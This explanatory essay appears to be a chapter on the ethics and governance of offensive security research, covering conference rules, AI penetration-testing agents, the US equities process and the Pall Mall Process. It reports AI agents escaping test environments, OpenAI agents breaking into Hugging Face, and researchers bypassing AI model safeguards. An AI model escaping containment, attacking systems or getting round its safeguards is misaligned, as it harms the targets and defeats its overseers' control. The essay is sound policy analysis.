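The best-known guidance for security researchers is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. It would apply, for example, to a university researcher who wants to send a test video to thousands of phones to count how many have a flaw she found.

The report has four principles. *Respect for persons* means getting phone owners' informed consent and protecting vulnerable people. *Beneficence* means weighing the value of Mara's count against the risk of crashing someone's phone, and reducing that risk. *Justice* means sharing burdens and benefits fairly, so she shouldn't test only in a country whose users will never get the patch. *Respect for law and public interest* means obeying the law and being open about her methods. The principles don't specify how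 many crashed phones a good statistic would justify.

The department has since archived the report without replacing it, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). Academic conferences still refer to it. They have more power over researchers because an academic career in security depends heavily on publishing at a few of them.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Authors must include a separate ethics section in which they say who is affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the harms, or list those that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds,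 but none requires every paper to discuss misuse.

Conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only after the research is done. In one well-known case, researchers tested whether they could slip flawed code into the Linux kernel without telling the volunteers who maintain it. Their university's review board decided that this wasn't research on human subjects, and a leading conference accepted the paper. The researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Several conferences then set up ethics committees, but these also review only completed work.

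Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them. Most of those 839 covered theory, system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and reported no specific flaws or experiments on people, so the omission is less serious than it sounds. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Authors seem to write most about the duties they know best. Disclosure of vulnerabilities came up in 257 papers, and weighing risks against benefits in 159.

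The researchers also interviewed 24 people in the field, some of whom had served on ethics committees. Several had dropped projects because they couldn't find an ethical way to do them, so those projects don't appear in counts of published papers. The interviewees disagreed about where the limits are. One complained of colleagues who consider it wrong to attack an American company's firewall but acceptable to breach China's national one. Reviewers can judge only the write-up, and another interviewee said of reviewing, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically."

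Many interviewees wanted a body that researchers could consult before they start a project. Such a body could have stopped the Linux experiment, but nobody knew who would staff it or pay for it.

### Naming a risk and reducing it

The first version of Happe and Cito's review, in 2025, covered 15 papers about AI attack prototypes, 13 of which discussed ethics. For the revised version, Happe and Cito looked more closely at how authors had dealt with the risks, examining 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors had built AI agents for penetration testing. In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the tool or its methods. In only 15%, they reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or describing defences that work specifically against AI attackers.

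Acknowledging that a tool could be misused does not hinder an attacker. If Mara writes that criminals could use her agent and then posts the code, a thief can still download it. To reduce the risk, she has to restrict something the thief needs or improve his victims' defenses. She could make people apply for the code, or publish a way to detect the agent along with it.

Researchers described safeguards in 91% of the papers, but these mostly protected the experiment. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes tests on a university's live network. A team member watched every session and could kill the agent's program, shut down its computer or cut its connection. These precautions were sensible for the university, but they don't protect anyone from a stranger who runs a copy of the agent elsewhere.

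The team that ran that test argues that releasing such tools adds very little risk, because others have published similar ones and they are easy to build. This is plausible for any single release, but each release also strengthens the argument for the next one. By Happe and Cito's count, 21 of the 54 prototypes already had public code.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, includes a small measure that does affect outsiders. It releases the test software and results but withholds the full logs, which would have given readers a ready-made collection of attack code.

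Happe and Cito also found nine papers whose authors had bypassed an AI model's safeguards. None of them reported telling the company that made the model, which is odd because security researchers normally report flaws to the vendor. They may have seen the bypass as a way to run the experiment rather than as a finding.

The review covers only what the papers report. Some teams may have withheld their code for safety without saying so, since 43% of the papers don't mention whether it is available. If all of those papers are counted as taking precautions, and general security advice counts too, the share with some countermeasure rises to 70%. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting harms.

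### Proposals for autonomous attack tools

In their July 2026 paper on the ethics of AI agents that carry out attacks, Happe and colleagues argue that older codes assume a tool behaves predictably, has limited effects and is used by skilled people. AI agents break all three assumptions. Coordinated disclosure, for example, requires a particular flaw and a vendor to tell, so someone who builds an agent that attacks whatever its user chooses has nobody to notify.

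Separate rules have been proposed for researchers, toolmakers, AI companies and governments. The table shows how well the main ones would work against a criminal who wants to use a security tool.

| Proposal | What it could prevent | What a criminal can do |
|---|---|---|
| A person oversees the agent outside the laboratory | Accidents and attacks on the wrong system | Approve the attack |
| The tool logs its actions | Disputes about what the agent did | Remove the logging |
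| The maker publishes which actions the tool refuses and which it can't reliably refuse | Overconfidence among honest users | Use the list to find safeguards to remove |
| AI companies keep models with strong attack skills closed and verify customers | Anonymous use of the best models | Use an open-weight model or a verified customer's account |
| Researchers assess misuse before they publish | Careless releases | Use tools from people who skip the assessment |

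Most of these proposals protect honest users from mistakes, which is worthwhile because an agent can damage a hospital's network in minutes. Happe and colleagues call human oversight a safety measure, not a security one, and acknowledge that voluntary codes don't restrain criminals. Governments could make oversight compulsory for banks and other regulated companies, where inspectors could check it.

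An assessment made at publication can also go out of date. Cochise, an attack agent that two of the paper's three authors built, became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer AI models. A reviewer of the original tool would have assessed something much weaker than what people can run now.

Closed models also have a drawback for defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use an Anthropic model to investigate. Its safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model. Happe and colleagues generally favour open models for this kind of reason, but make an exception for models with offensive skills.

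Happe and colleagues also make a more demanding proposal, modeled on biology. Biologists who work with dangerous organisms follow graded safety levels, and institutions review some experiments for possible misuse. Attack research would have similar levels, and boards would judge the risk of a tool spreading before anyone published it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would stay in an isolated environment.

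The comparison with dual-use biology is useful but fails in several ways. For years, US reviewers of dual-use biology worked from a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. No such list is possible for general-purpose AI agents, because the same agent may be harmless on a practice server and dangerous on a power company's network. Software is also harder to inspect than a laboratory, since anyone can copy it to a laptop. Isolation is less dependable too, as agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into outside systems in 2026.

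Advance review would probably work best for large projects that depend on a university, a public grant or an expensive test network, because the funder could refuse to pay. It would do little to stop a hobbyist who connects an open model to free tools.

### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret and use it to attack others. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017.

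An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State, Justice and Defense, and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

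The charter sets out four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix.
- **Operations:** how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military work, and whether there is another way to get the same result.
- **Business:** what would happen to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known.
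- **Foreign relations:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, which is a long time to wait now that bug collisions are becoming more common.

Under the exceptions, sensitive operations and agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the government may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details. A broker who wants to keep an exploit secret can therefore write a contract that makes review difficult or impossible.

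Outsiders can see very little of this. In its first public count, for 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which it had reviewed in earlier years. It didn't say how many it kept, so the share it disclosed could be 95% (if it kept two) or 39% (if it kept 60). Even a full count could mislead, because a single flaw can matter more than dozens of others. The NSA used the Windows exploit EternalBlue for more than five years. After thieves obtained and published it, other attackers built it into WannaCry.

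The agencies that use exploits also sit on the board and vote. Congress can receive more detailed reports, but the charter gives a company or citizen harmed by a bad decision no obvious way to challenge it, because the process is executive policy.

Other countries' stockpiles remain outside the process. *ExTRUST* (2023) explains that an international version is difficult because revealing a stockpile gives up a tactical advantage. The paper proposes that states describe their exploits in a standard format and compare them using cryptography that reveals only the matches. They could then disclose the matching flaws, which at least two states already know about. States would not need to trust each other, but the method can't make a state enter its best exploits.

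### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to curb the spread and abuse of commercial hacking tools. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its first detailed result was a voluntary code for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

Governments that support the code promise to consider human rights when they license exports, and to approve sales only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) offers them practical help with licensing. The governments also promise to create a process for deciding what to do with flaws they discover, as the United States already has, and to set up independent oversight of their own hacking.

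Several of the code's provisions address problems that Mara or Larkfield might cause. Governments would consider barring irresponsible vendors from public contracts and requiring their suppliers to know who their customers are. They would also look for ways to discourage former government hackers from misusing their skills, as the three Americans who went to work in the Emirates did.

The code's wording is weak, with 17 of its 47 practices beginning with a promise to explore opportunities. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the code does not prohibit buying high-risk spyware or require governments to tell vendors about the zero-days they buy or use. The Center also worries that the code's mention of controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing.

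*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* had 21 supporters at its launch in April 2025. The United States, Romania, Finland, South Korea, Latvia and Belgium had joined by that October, according to its update log, bringing the total to 27. The code can't directly restrain governments that haven't signed it, including Russia, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Freedom House counts 48 governments that pursue exiled critics abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

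But journalists and researchers have documented spyware attacks on opposition politicians or reporters in Poland, Hungary and Greece, all of which support the code. The code therefore applies to some of the governments whose conduct needs to change, though each judges its own compliance.

The process then turned to industry, inviting vulnerability researchers and exploit developers to a consultation in December 2025, according to techUK's *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025). Under the resulting guidelines, published on 11 November 2026, companies should check their customers, control access to their tools, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk.

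Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines, although 43 countries had sent representatives to the conference. At least 13 supporters of the 2025 code therefore did not endorse them. Companies did not have to sign anything and there are no penalties, so any pressure will have to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. Some participants have complained that Britain and France promote their own spyware industries while trying to limit other countries' access.

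Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that campaigners had asked for more, including mandatory kill switches that would let a vendor disable a misused tool. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Starks that countries were acting at home but that there was no real way to report or track their actions. A public register of which vendors each government had rejected, and why, would be a more useful next step than another statement of principles.

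### What vendors and brokers promise

Vendors have long had their own codes. Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company, promised to sell only to governments that were not on American, European or United Nations blacklists. Its leaked files included a €480,000 invoice to the intelligence service of Sudan, then under a European arms embargo.

Terms on how customers may use a product are harder still to enforce. Exodus Intelligence, a Texas company, sold subscribers information about zero-days. In 2021 its chief executive told Forbes that India had apparently taken a Windows flaw from the service and used it against targets in Pakistan and China. He said customers were free to use the research for attacks, but that this went too far, and he had cut India off. Exodus couldn't take back the flaw India already had. The attacks became public only because Kaspersky, an antivirus company with no part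 in the sale, detected them.

A vendor that runs a complete spyware system has more control, because it can keep logs and switch the service off. NSO Group said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, but nobody outside the company could check how many it should have disconnected.

Customers can also refuse an audit. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including an Italian journalist, that someone had targeted them with spyware from Paragon, an Israeli firm. Paragon said it ended its Italian contracts after the government turned down an offer to help find out whether anyone had used the spyware on the journalist. Officials gave a different account of how the contracts ended. If Paragon's version is right, the company enforced its terms to some extent, but the journalist still didn't find out who had targeted him. Italy backed the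 Pall Mall code in spring 2025 and endorsed the industry guidelines the following year.

Bans on resale are the weakest of these rules. In 2012 the founder of VUPEN, the French exploit dealer, told Forbes that his company sold only to approved governments but could not ensure that a buyer wouldn't pass an exploit on. A seller could trace leaks by giving each buyer a slightly different copy. That would help catch careless resellers, but a skilled buyer could rewrite the exploit from scratch.

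More than 155 technology firms have made a broader pledge by joining the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2025), whose principles include "no offense". Customers can hold members to this pledge, but firms whose business is selling attacks have no reason to join.

### Whether strict rules drive researchers to worse buyers

Conferences reject papers every year, but the other rules carry few publicly visible penalties. Academics who submit their work for review are also among the people least likely to sell an exploit to a criminal.

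| Rule | What an outsider can see | Who checks | After a breach | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference ethics rules | The published paper | Reviewers | Rejection | Anyone who doesn't publish there |
| Proposals for AI attack tools | What the maker chooses to publish | Reviewers or regulators, if they adopt them | No penalty yet | Anyone who alters the tool |
| US equities process | Its charter and a count of disclosures | The agencies involved, and Congress in part | No public penalty | Other governments and some secret purchases |
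| Pall Mall code for states | The list of supporters | Each government | Criticism | Governments that haven't signed |
| Pall Mall guidelines for industry | The governments that endorsed them | Governments that buy or license | Possibly a lost contract or licence | Firms with other customers |
| Vendors' own terms | Little, until someone finds a victim | The vendor | Loss of service | A buyer who already has the exploit |

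A common objection to making any of these rules stricter is that researchers will go elsewhere. If respectable buyers demand a licence, an interview and months of paperwork, a researcher may sell instead to a broker who pays within a week and asks no questions. This concern is serious because most researchers are honest, which is also why background checks are inefficient. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 exploit developers would sell to an abusive buyer, and a strict rule stops five of them. If the rule also drives five of the 90 careful developers to careless brokers whose customers do as much harm, it has not reduced the harm.

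There is some evidence of such movement. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could easily export hacking tools from 102 to 37 in late 2021, and Israeli researchers have since helped turn Barcelona into a centre for the trade. The low cost of living and good weather also attracted them, so the export rules may not have been the main cause. The governments behind the Pall Mall code mention the risk of "strategic relocation by irresponsible actors".

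Researchers who move abroad don't always escape the rules. A company in Barcelona still needs a licence under EU rules to export listed tools outside the Union, although Spain hasn't signed the Pall Mall code. Many researchers would also refuse to work for an abusive buyer at any price, and sanctions make some of those sales a crime. The three Americans who moved to the Emirati company were not fleeing burdensome rules on honest research, so a looser code of ethics would hardly have kept them at home.

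The objection is stronger against rules that make every researcher prove her innocence than against rules for buyers. If US agencies refused to deal with any broker that wouldn't name its other customers, Larkfield would have to answer or lose its only two clients, and Mara would have no extra forms to fill in. Some brokers would sell outside the American market instead, so the rule would work better if other large buyers adopted it too. It would also help if careful buyers paid promptly, since a researcher who has waited months for her money has a reason to try someone else.
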